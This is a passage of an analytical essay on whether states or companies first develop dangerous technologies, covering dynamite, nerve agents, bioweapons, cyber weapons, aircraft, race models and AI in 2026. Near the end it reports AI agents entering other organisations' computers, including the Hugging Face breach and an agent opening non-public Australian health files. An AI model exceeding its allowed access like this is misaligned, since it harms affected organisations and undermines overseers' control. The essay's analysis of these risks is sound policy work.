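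Modern biology may change this. Ruttan, who thinks the military was behind most of the important American technologies of the last century, treats biotechnology as the main exception. Private foundations and government bodies such as the National Institutes of Health paid for nearly all the early work, much of it at universities. When the American and Soviet militaries became interested in using biotechnology for weapons, they had to turn to university and health laboratories for the skills. In 2002 a team at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that it had built a poliovirus from scratch using the virus's published genetic sequence. A Pentagon research agency paid for part of the project, but the scientists had chosen the problem. In 2017 a Canadian university team announced that it had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, with money from a drug company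 that wanted a better vaccine.

Neither virus was a weapon, and Aum's failures suggest that turning a laboratory virus into one is hard. But the order of development has changed. Governments made the first biological weapons because nobody else wanted them. Universities and companies have their own reasons to be the first to build a virus, because they want to study it or make vaccines.

### Cyber weapons

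A cyber weapon is software used to damage or disable other people's computers, or the machines those computers control. In 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the first program to do this widely. It copied itself across the early internet and slowed thousands of computers until they were useless, though he apparently did not intend the damage. The first program known to destroy industrial equipment came from governments. Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted making it.

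The case that bears most directly on safety involves the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The NSA found a flaw in Microsoft's Windows and wrote a tool, EternalBlue, that used it to break into computers. According to former officials, the agency kept the flaw secret for more than five years because the tool was so useful for spying. Somebody then stole the tool, and the NSA apparently warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool online. Nobody has publicly established who its members were.

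Four weeks later, on 12 May, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It scrambled their files, and the attackers demanded money to restore them. In England it disrupted about a third of the health service's hospital trusts, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, within hours found a way to stop it. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. Estimates of the damage run into billions of dollars, while the attackers collected only about $140,000 in ransom.

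NotPetya followed on 27 June. According to the American and British governments, Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It looked like another demand for ransom, but victims could not have recovered their files even by paying. It spread far beyond Ukraine, and the Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and lost up to $300 million. A White House estimate put the total damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya combined EternalBlue, which came from a government, with a method of stealing passwords that a private enthusiast, the French programmer Benjamin Delpy, had published to show Microsoft that its software was weak.

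The Soviet Union stole the design of the Nagasaki bomb but still needed nearly four years to build the plants and make the plutonium. By contrast, anyone who downloaded EternalBlue, the exploit used in WannaCry and NotPetya, had a complete weapon, and copies cost nothing. A state can therefore lose even a large lead in software in a day.

Some of the damage might have happened anyway. Criminals and hobbyists had released very destructive programs for years without help from the NSA. Conficker, for example, infected millions of computers from 2008 using a different flaw in Windows. Many of the victims in 2017 had not installed a fix that Microsoft had released two months earlier. But the flaw stayed open for five years because the NSA chose not to report it. If the agency had reported it at once, most computers would have had the fix long before anyone attacked. The NSA would have lost a good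 source of intelligence, whose value outsiders cannot judge.

A private group that had found the flaw might instead have sold it to criminals or to a government, since several governments buy such flaws from private dealers. So the episode is better evidence that stockpiling these tools is dangerous than that states handle them worse than companies do. Any lead states have may also be shrinking, as companies now sell AI systems that can find flaws on their own.

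### Aircraft and computers, read two ways

Aircraft and computers have civilian as well as military uses, and economists disagree about who deserves the credit for them. It is fairly clear, though, that private actors achieved powered flight first. In 1898 the US War Department gave Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, $50,000 to build a flying machine that could carry a person. The machine fell into the Potomac on 8 December 1903. Nine days later the Wright brothers, who owned a bicycle shop and had spent about $1,000, flew at Kitty Hawk. Flight depended on what Ord calls insight as well as on money, and the Wrights understood better than Langley how to control an aircraft in the air.

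Ruttan focuses more on what happened after the Wrights' first flight. The army ordered its first aeroplane from them about four years later, and in his account the military was closely involved from then on. NACA, a government research body, tested and improved every American aeroplane and aircraft engine that served in the Second World War. In the late 1940s Boeing wanted to build a jet airliner but doubted that early sales would cover the cost of developing it. An air force contract for a jet tanker, which refuels bombers in flight, solved the problem, and the airliner became the Boeing 707. Boeing developed the larger 747 from its design for a military transport, after losing the transport contract to Lockheed.

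In Brauer's account of the same years, civilians were ahead. By 1908, when the German army became interested in airships, Count Zeppelin's third airship had already made 45 flights. A German airline was carrying paying passengers in airships before the First World War. Brauer suggests that aeroplanes won mainly because airships were easy to shoot down, a weakness that matters in war but not for carrying passengers. If so, military funding may have gone towards improving the wrong kind of aircraft for eighty years.

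The airship is probably a bad example of a lost civilian alternative, because several of the most famous ones crashed in peacetime, including the British R101 in 1930 and the *Hindenburg* in 1937, and aeroplanes soon became much faster. But Brauer's general point is still right. Ruttan shows that the air force helped to pay for the 707, but not what Boeing or a rival would have built without that help.

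The same argument has been made about computers. Ruttan begins with ENIAC, which the University of Pennsylvania built with army money and finished in 1946. Its first program simulated how a hydrogen bomb might ignite. He says IBM decided to sell commercial computers because of the Korean War, and that an air defence system called SAGE pushed the company towards machines built with transistors. As late as 1960, military and related buyers accounted for almost 80 percent of semiconductor sales. Orders on that scale let manufacturers learn to make the parts cheaply.

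Brauer answers that John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry in the United States, and Konrad Zuse in Germany, had working digital machines by 1941. He thinks the war "just happened to come along" when computing was ready for a large sponsor. He also argues that military secrecy held the field back. Britain's wartime code-breaking computer, Colossus, is evidence for this, because the government kept it secret until the 1970s and few engineers could learn from it. Zuse's 1941 machine is weaker evidence for Brauer's view of the war's role, because a German aviation research institute paid part of its cost.

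Much of this disagreement disappears once we separate who built a technology first from how quickly it then developed. Brauer's best evidence concerns who was first, and he is right about flight and at least partly right about computing. Ruttan's best evidence concerns speed after the first device existed, and it is hard to believe that airlines alone would have paid for jet engines as early as the air force did. Neither has good evidence of what would have happened without the military. Brauer comes closest with the race to launch the first American satellite. The army's launcher, developed from a missile, succeeded on 31 January 1958, and a rocket that came from weather research succeeded six weeks later. But a naval laboratory ran the second project, so the race does not test private enterprise.

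### What decides the order

Fixed cost is the money a developer must spend before it has anything to use or sell. Nuclear weapons had by far the highest fixed cost of the eight technologies, and a state built them first. Dynamite, the first aeroplane and the first synthetic virus were cheap, and private actors made them first. But cost doesn't explain the other cases in which a state came first. Cocks's method of encryption cost almost nothing to devise, and a large company could easily have afforded an early biological weapons programme.

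Whether a technology had a civilian market explains more about who developed it first. Private actors led with dynamite, which was useful for mining and railways, with aeroplanes, which promised to carry people, and with synthetic viruses, which help researchers. States led with nuclear bombs, nerve agent shells and biological weapons, which only governments had a lawful use for. States also led with public-key cryptography, but this exception is understandable, because in 1970 few people outside governments and banks needed to send secret messages by computer. Companies took over once more people did. Cyber weapons fit the pattern less well. They have no lawful civilian use, but the skills needed to make them are also used to protect computers, and they have a criminal market that barely exists for the other weapons.

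The market also explains why companies stop where they do. IG Farben and ICI both went as far as an insecticide, just as ICI and Union Minière had been willing to go as far as nuclear power. Private actors are therefore most likely to develop a destructive technology first when the dangerous product is also the one they can sell, as with dynamite. Nerve agents were closely related to insecticides but were not the same product, and a company discovered the poison but left the army to make it into a weapon.

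A bottleneck affects how long a government's lead lasts more than it affects who comes first. Governments have never lost their lead in nuclear weapons, partly because fissile material is so hard to get. Nerve agents had no such obvious bottleneck, and governments lost that lead after about fifty years. They tried to create a bottleneck with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and lets inspectors check how industry uses certain chemicals. Software has no material bottleneck, and WannaCry came four weeks after EternalBlue was published.

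Secrecy can turn a private discovery into a government lead, as the German decree did with tabun. This works only if the government hears of the discovery before the public does and few other people are about to repeat it. The British Admiralty kept Szilard's patent secret, but that did not stop Hahn from publishing the discovery of fission. GCHQ kept its encryption method secret for 24 years, but Britain's lead lasted only about three years before Diffie and Hellman published the idea.

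### Two ways of sorting technologies

Political scientists have tried to build general classifications from such differences. In *Technological change and international relations*, Drezner (2019) highlights the nature of the technology and how much the public sector drives the innovation. If we use fixed cost as a proxy for the nature of the technology, the cases fall into four groups.

| | Public sector drives it | Private sector drives it |
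|---|---|---|
| High fixed cost | Nuclear weapons; nerve agent factories | Jet airliners, with military help |
| Low fixed cost | Public-key cryptography before 1976; EternalBlue | Dynamite; the first aeroplanes; synthetic viruses |

If states led only when a project was too expensive for anyone else, the lower left group would be nearly empty. Governments led there because they wanted something before anyone else did. Drezner's scheme sorts technologies partly by who drives the innovation, which is useful for studying their effects on world politics, his subject, but can't explain why states or companies drove it. Only the cost half of the scheme predicts the order, and its predictions are wrong in several of the eight cases.

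Cronin (2020), in *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, divides technological revolutions into closed and open ones. In a closed revolution, the important systems are expensive, rare and hard to build. Governments pay for them over long periods and restrict access through secrecy and security clearances. In an open revolution, commerce drives the technology, and ordinary people can buy it, adapt it and combine it with other things. Cronin says closed technologies, such as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, "proliferate" from one holder to the next, while open ones, such as railways and radio, "diffuse".

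On this account, innovation was closed for most of the twentieth century, which makes that period a poor guide to the present. The better comparison is the late nineteenth century, when tinkerers produced radio, aeroplanes and high explosives. In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, Cronin says dynamite was partly responsible for the start of modern terrorism, which spread among anarchists, nationalists and social revolutionaries from the late 1860s. She dates the return of open innovation to about 1993, when the US government deliberately released technologies it had funded to commercial developers.

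Dynamite and nuclear weapons fit Cronin's distinction between open and closed development well, but most of the other cases change from one type to the other as they develop. Nerve agents began in commercial research and became closed when the German army took them over. Aircraft began with tinkerers, and today's stealth fighters are among Cronin's examples of closed development. Researchers developed public-key cryptography secretly at GCHQ and openly at Stanford within a few years of each other. EternalBlue was a closed government tool until somebody published it.

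Whether a technology is open therefore often depends on government policy. The German government kept secret a technology that a company had discovered, while the American government gave the public access to several it had funded. But once thousands of firms and hobbyists can make something, as they soon could with aeroplanes, a government can no longer control who has the ordinary version, though it can still build the best version in secret.

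## When should the order of development change the risk?

A government that develops a dangerous technology early gains time to prepare for others acquiring it, but it also lengthens the period in which something can go wrong. A small model helps show when the preparation reduces risk by more than the longer period adds.

### A worked example

Suppose a technology could cause a catastrophe, and we track the risk for 100 years. A state that holds the technology adds 0.2 percentage points of risk each year. Private actors who hold it add 1 point a year if the world is unprepared and 0.3 points if it is prepared, meaning that licences, guarded materials and defences are already in place when they get the technology. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any technology.

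The chance of a catastrophe at some point in the century is

risk = 1 − exp(−sum of yearly risks)

where exp is the exponential function. If the state has the technology for all 100 years and private actors have it for the last 60, with the world prepared, the sum is 100 × 0.002 + 60 × 0.003 = 0.38 and the risk is 32 percent.

| State starts | Private actors start | World prepared? | Sum | Risk over 100 years |
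|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | Year 40 | Yes | 0.38 | 32% |
| Year 40 | Year 40 | No | 0.72 | 51% |
| Year 0 | Never | Not needed | 0.20 | 18% |
| Year 40 | Never | Not needed | 0.12 | 11% |
| Year 0 | Year 20, after a leak | Yes | 0.44 | 36% |
| Year 0 | Year 40 | No | 0.80 | 55% |
| Year 0 | Year 20, after a leak | No | 1.00 | 63% |

If private actors would develop the technology in year 40 anyway, an early state programme that uses its lead to prepare cuts the risk from 51 to 32 percent. The forty extra years of state ownership add 0.08 to the sum, but preparation subtracts 0.42. If private actors would never develop it, the early programme raises the risk from 11 to 18 percent, because the extra years of state ownership still add risk and there are no private actors to prepare for.

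In practice, nobody knows whether private actors will develop the technology. If preparation is certain to work, the early programme lowers the risk when private actors have more than about a 26 percent chance of developing the technology in year 40. If they are certain to develop it then, but the government may waste its lead, the programme lowers the risk only if preparation has at least a 16 percent chance of working. If they have only an even chance of developing it, preparation needs about a 45 percent chance of working.

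Leaks make the early programme less attractive. When a leak lets private actors develop the technology earlier, in year 20, the risk is 36 percent if the world has finished preparing in half the time and 63 percent if it has not. The second figure is higher than the risk with no early programme. A leak increases the risk most when private actors would never have developed the technology on their own, raising it from 11 percent to at least 36 percent.

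The example makes the early programme look better than it should, because it assumes that a state that does not start in year 0 will wait until year 40 and have no lead. The wartime programmes probably brought the atomic bomb forward by only 4 to 14 years, and no private actor is known to have built one since. If the state would otherwise have started in year 10, it would still have had thirty years to prepare. If that is enough time, starting in year 10 gives a risk of 30 percent and starting in year 0 gives 32 percent, so the extra decade only adds risk. A state lead can therefore be valuable even when accelerating the technology is not.

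The result also depends heavily on the risk from states. If that risk is about 1.05 percent a year, forty extra years of state ownership would add as much risk as preparation removes. The years without nuclear war since 1949 are too few to show whether the true figure is 0.2 percent or 1 percent. People who agree about what private actors might do could therefore still disagree about whether a government should start early.

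Finally, the example covers only 100 years, so a later start always means fewer years of danger. This cutoff is reasonable if somebody will invent a defence by about year 100, regardless of when the weapon appears. But if a defence always takes sixty years to develop after the weapon appears, delaying the weapon only postpones the danger.

### Easy nukes

How hard a technology is to develop affects both whether private actors will develop it and whether a government can prepare for them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. In this thought experiment, "easy nukes", the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

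Szilard and Einstein might have persuaded Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. Bostrom expects the ban would have failed. Some of the physicists who lost their jobs would have worked out why. Government staff would have leaked the secret, spies would have carried it abroad, and foreign scientists would have discovered it independently. The government could then have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed, and some people would already have hidden a supply.

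Bostrom generalises from this example. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing serious crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve collective problems, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half lasting over a decade.

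He distinguishes four ways for this to happen. A weapon may be so easy to use that a few people with destructive motives are enough to bring it about, as with easy nukes. Powerful actors may have strong reasons to use a weapon, for example if striking first could destroy the other side's ability to retaliate. Millions of people may each do a little harm that adds up, as in a much worse version of global warming. Or a technology may carry a hidden danger that nobody intends to release.

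In the worked example, the private risk corresponds to easy weapons and the state risk to rivalry between powerful actors. The example does not fit a hidden danger, which may strike on the first use rather than pose a risk every year. For such a danger, who develops the technology first matters less than how carefully they check it. Bostrom imagines that in 1942 the physicists had found a 1 percent chance that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. The Manhattan Project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. An early start ought to allow time for checks, but a state that starts early because it fears a rival may not have that time.

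If nuclear weapons were easy to make, private actors would certainly build them, but a government's lead would be almost useless. Governments could guard the scarce material that real nuclear weapons require, but that scarcity also makes it doubtful that private actors would have built them soon. An early state programme should therefore help most with technologies that private actors will master eventually but not at once. Bostrom points out that a new weapon might need special equipment and training for its first few years. Closer screening of staff at a few laboratories could then reduce the risk while governments worked on a more lasting solution. For biology, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of anyone being able to buy a synthesis machine.

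A weapon that does more damage can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make. Bostrom compares two weapons that would each take five semi-skilled people a year to make. If the weapon is one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If it is a disease that could kill billions from a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

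This means some kinds of preparation may reduce the risk only a little. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to commit such attacks might cut the risk from easy weapons by only 5 or 10 percent. We don't know within several powers of ten how few attackers it would take to cause a catastrophe, so half as many may still be far too many. He therefore considers constant surveillance, in which everyone wears cameras and microphones that software monitors. At about $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP. Bostrom acknowledges that this could have very serious downsides, but he does not try to weigh them. Surveillance would also do little about rivalry between states, since a government that can watch all its citizens can still start a war.

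Bostrom doesn't claim that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote that many people believe small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, computers and so on, but that he had not yet seen data showing this trend. He also worried that planning around extreme and unlikely cases leads to bad policy, much as lawyers say that unusual cases make bad law.

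Aum Shinrikyo's poor results support Hanson's view. But a sudden discovery like easy nukes would not show up in past data, so the lack of a trend is only somewhat reassuring. The thought experiment shows that private access could be disastrous but not how likely that is, so we can't use it to decide whether the private risk in the worked example should be 1 percent a year or 0.01 percent.

### Changing the order on purpose

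Governments can also try to control which technologies arrive first, by slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. Bostrom calls this differential technological development. It can be worthwhile even if everything that can be invented eventually will be, because a defence is most useful if it exists before the weapon.

Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives historical examples where a different order of development might have been better. If Europeans had developed vaccines before they began long sea voyages, they could have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas. If rockets had come before nuclear weapons, people might have settled on other planets first, and a nuclear war would have been less likely to kill everyone. The rocket example is far-fetched, but the vaccine example is plausible because people in China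 were inoculating against smallpox by 1549.

Sandberg describes three kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies change the dangerous thing itself, as coded locks do for nuclear weapons. Defensive technologies reduce the harm the dangerous thing does without changing the thing itself, as a vaccine does for a disease. Substitutes do the same job with less danger, as solar power can when it replaces coal.

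To see what this implies for a state programme, write W for the year in which a weapon arrives and D for the year in which a good defence arrives. If the weapon comes first, the dangerous period lasts D − W years. A programme that brings the weapon forward by a years and the defence forward by d years changes the length of that period by

a − d

A programme shortens the dangerous period between a weapon and its defence only if it speeds up the defence by more than the weapon. The Manhattan Project lengthened that period, since it hastened the bomb and there is still no good defence against a large nuclear attack. Bostrom suggests there may never be one. If so, changing the order of inventions cannot make nuclear weapons safe, and the value of a lead depends on treaties, inspections and control of materials.

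Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, say that the approach requires people to be able to foresee what a technology will do and change the timing of its arrival. They find that both are sometimes possible. Before anyone built a nuclear bomb, it was clear that it would be far more destructive than ordinary explosives, because nuclear reactions release much more energy than chemical ones. In other cases, even a government with an early lead has failed to foresee a technology's military use. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in developing a stealth bomber.

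A government may also recognise a danger and still fail to act. Sandberg notes that American officials ordered coded locks for nuclear weapons in the 1960s, but resentment in the armed forces delayed their use for many years, and officers may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. The United States had invented a good safety measure and had the authority to require it, but this did not ensure that its own forces used it properly.

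Slowing down the dangerous technology is usually harder. Sandberg reviewed past bans and found that they tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible plants, when few people want it, or when one authority makes the decisions. None of the bans was completely effective. Nuclear weapons meet some of these conditions, and software meets almost none.

Bans get weaker as the number of actors grows, because it takes only one to release something harmful. Suppose 20 laboratories could each publish a dangerous method, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that at least one publishes is

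1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

This is known as the unilateralist's curse. Sandberg points out that the same effect helps when the technology is protective, because only one funder has to see its value. Having many independent companies and universities can therefore be dangerous when a technology is harmful, but useful when the world needs a defence against it.

Preparing for a dangerous technology also does not always require somebody to build it first. Large quantum computers could break most of today's encryption, and Sandberg describes how the NSA, Google and others have been developing encryption to withstand them before such machines exist. The theory was good enough for them to know what to defend against. Where this is possible, a government can get most of the benefits of an early programme without adding years in which it holds the weapon. This would be harder with a technology whose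 dangers only become clear in use.

### When competitors cut corners

The worked example gives states and private actors a fixed risk per year, but people take more risks when they think a rival may beat them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this. The paper is about AI, but the model applies to any race in which finishing first is very valuable.

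In the model, n teams compete. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, where e is enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team values a rival's success as much as its own when e = 0, and no more than a disaster when e = 1.

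Suppose no team knows any capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, it gains se/µ times that amount from its better chance of winning, but loses 1/n times that amount because it is more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. The teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss are equal, which gives

s = µ/(en)

or complete safety if that figure is above 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger µ increases it, because differences in skill then matter more than the small advantage a team can get by skipping precautions.

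The table below uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to show the chance of disaster when e is 1 and µ is 2.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With e at 0.5 and µ at 6, the risk is about 2 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five.

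Knowing more about rivals can also increase the risk, because teams that discover they are close will take fewer precautions to get ahead. But this is only true on average. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the next team divided by e. If the lead is at least as large as e, the leader takes every precaution. A state that knows it is far ahead therefore has no reason to hurry. In 1942 the United States was far ahead of Germany but did not know it, and behaved as if the race were close.

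Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, object to the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Research involves luck, so in their model of two states a lead only improves the odds. If k₁ and k₂ are the scores, the first state wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

where m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.5, the stronger state wins 62 percent of the time if m is 1 and more than 99 percent of the time if m is 10. They find that when each state can see the other's capability, the race is more dangerous than when each knows only its own only if m is high. Otherwise the danger falls, because states that see a large gap compete less. This weakens the case for secrecy in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Developing an entirely new weapon involves a lot of luck, so better intelligence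 about rivals would probably make such a race safer.

A safer technology can also lead to more risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) imagine two rival states that gradually learn more about a technology. In each period, a state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version is more likely to win the contest but more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

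In one of their numerical examples, enmity is fairly low and the weaker version has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the powerful version's chance is above about 20 percent, both states can hold back while one is ahead, and use only the weaker version if they draw level. If it is below about 17 percent, both always use the most powerful version they have. Research that cut the danger of the powerful version from 21 to 16 percent would make a disaster more likely overall, because states would start using that version. Further improvements would eventually make the race safer, since the states could not become any more reckless. The effect matters less between bitter enemies, who may already be using the powerful version.

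In the same model, whether it is safer for one state to be well ahead depends on its rival. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind usually waits if it is only moderately hostile or not very capable, so the danger rises if it catches up. If it is very hostile and fairly capable, it may gamble on a technology it barely understands, and the danger falls if it catches up. A state's lead is therefore least safe when a very hostile rival is close enough to have a chance of winning.

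In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager suggest that a leading state could use its position to make a deal in which the state behind it agrees not to pursue a risky technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both may keep to the deal without anyone enforcing it, depending partly on the size of the gap between them. However, the shared knowledge may itself help the recipient build a weapon, as Atoms for Peace showed.

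These models fit states and companies differently. Stafford and colleagues assume that knowledge grows at a fixed speed, but the Soviet Union responded to Hiroshima by expanding its atomic bomb programme. They also assume that a disaster is worse than losing, and a government facing conquest might disagree. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is equally bad for every team. That is doubtful for companies, because their owners can lose no more than they invested, however many other people are harmed. But a government can force competing companies to take precautions or stop, while nobody can reliably do that to a powerful state.

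Replacing several companies with a state programme reduces the number of competitors, but it may lead other states to join the race, and states are likely to be more hostile to one another than companies are. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when no team knows any capability, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. With µ at 1, five companies with an enmity of 0.3 have a 33 percent chance of disaster, while two states with an enmity of 0.9 have a 44 percent chance.

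## What happens when companies come first, as they have with AI?

The leading competitors in AI are companies, and none of them is far ahead. Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic, wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

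### Why companies got there first

Only governments could lawfully buy an atomic bomb, whereas companies can sell AI models to almost anyone who works with words, numbers or software. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that two committees of the US Congress looked into American firms' use of Chinese models and found Airbnb using them in customer support and DoorDash running several families of them. AI resembles dynamite more than nerve agents in that its dangerous abilities come with its useful ones. A model that can find and repair faults in software can also find faults to exploit.

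AI developers could also start small. A small language model is useful enough that its developer can sell it, show investors the results and raise money for a larger one. If the larger one disappoints, the company still has the smaller one to sell. Investors could therefore decide at each step whether the next model was worth the money. The builder of an atomic bomb had to pay nearly the whole cost before learning whether it worked.

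The cost of developing AI has grown. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion that year, more than fifteen times the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project, though the money also pays for ordinary computing. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, about twice the cost of the Manhattan Project. Cost is therefore a much weaker reason to expect governments to come first than it was in 1942.

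The people who know how to build these systems mostly work for companies too. During the Second World War, physicists joined the government's project because they feared Hitler and because nobody else was paying for the work. An AI researcher today can choose among several companies that pay far more than the civil service. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls for the American government to rebuild its expertise.

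The American government may have accelerated AI even though companies came first. Tomasik noted in 2013 that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was already paying for a lot of public AI research.

### The forecast that governments would take over

Tomasik expected the US military to confiscate the leading AI project from Google or Facebook at some point, unless the military was already secretly ahead. He quoted Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, who predicted that once governments got serious about superhuman AI, they were "likely to out-resource any private company".

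By December 2026 the American government had not confiscated a leading developer or publicly outspent one. However, Altman's forecast was conditional, and the condition may not have been met. The American government spends about $7 trillion a year, so it could outspend the four largest investors if Congress wanted it to. The assumption that a government would want to build AI if it understood AI's importance has not held so far.

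Tomasik allowed for three ways AI might stay private: it might improve too suddenly for anyone to react, its developers might hide, or they might move to a country that would protect them. The companies instead worked openly, mostly at home, and announced each advance, so none of these describes what happened. He left out the possibility that a government would watch a company build something powerful and decide that a successful national company served its purposes well enough.

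The US government and AI companies are developing closer ties. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions voluntary testing of models by the NSA under a June 2026 executive order. That same month, President Trump said the government might take direct stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). A stake would give the government a share of the profits and perhaps some votes, but it would not turn the companies into a state programme unless the government also began to set their aims. Urenco, for example, is partly state-owned but still works for commercial customers.

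China is harder to classify. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, as part of a deliberate national strategy backed by state policy and capital. The committee's chairman wants to ban these models from American government systems, so he has some reason to emphasise Beijing's role. Even if the committee is right, a government can subsidise a company and encourage it to give its products away without directing its research. Either country could also have a secret state project. GCHQ's early work on encryption stayed hidden for more than twenty years, so any claim that companies lead should be treated with caution.

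### What the private lead has meant in 2026

In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber capabilities, the top level in its own safety framework. Axios reported that the company would give only a small group of testers access to the full cyber capabilities. States had used cyber weapons years earlier, so Astra does not make private actors first in that field. But a private company rated the danger of its own product on its own scale, then decided who could use the dangerous capabilities. The Manhattan Project's leaders also judged the danger of their own work when they calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but they answered to a president.

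Companies' AI systems have also caused trouble that nobody told them to cause. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases in which their agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had got into other organisations' computers. The best-known case was the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

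In an earlier case, an OpenAI agent doing research opened non-public files in an Australian government portal for health statistics in June, according to UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026). Investigators found that the agent had not compromised patients' confidential data, but OpenAI did not tell the Australian authorities about the incident until September. In November the government published 18 recommendations, including mandatory reporting of dangerous AI behaviour.

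A government laboratory testing similar agents could have made similar mistakes, so these incidents can't simply be blamed on companies having developed AI first. A government laboratory would not necessarily have disclosed them sooner, either. The Soviet government kept silent about Sverdlovsk for years, as the NSA did about EternalBlue. The three-month delay in Australia is a good argument for a reporting law that covers both private and government laboratories.

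### Companies that pause themselves

Two of the leading developers slowed their own work. The Associated Press reported that in September OpenAI paused training of its latest models until it was confident that it had better safeguards. In November, Anthropic said it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow, and began training sensitive models on isolated computers to make the results harder to steal.

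A delay like Anthropic's is hard for outsiders to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date, nobody will see training begin, and Anthropic alone will decide when its precautions are good enough. The newsletter concedes that some delay probably happened, because Anthropic also described one in its share sale prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But it notes that the company released new products on schedule all autumn.

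The money that let companies take the lead also makes it harder for them to stop. According to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80 percent of it, so it would owe more than $400 billion even if it stopped training models. Groves also faced pressure from money already spent on the Manhattan Project, but he had no shareholders and no competitor a few months behind him.

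A six-week delay shows that a company will accept some disadvantage for the sake of safety when its rivals are close, but it is weak evidence of whether the company would accept a delay of a year.

### What governments have done about it

The American government's main response has been an agreement without legal force. On 29 September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times, they promised to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their systems from breaking into others' computers. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

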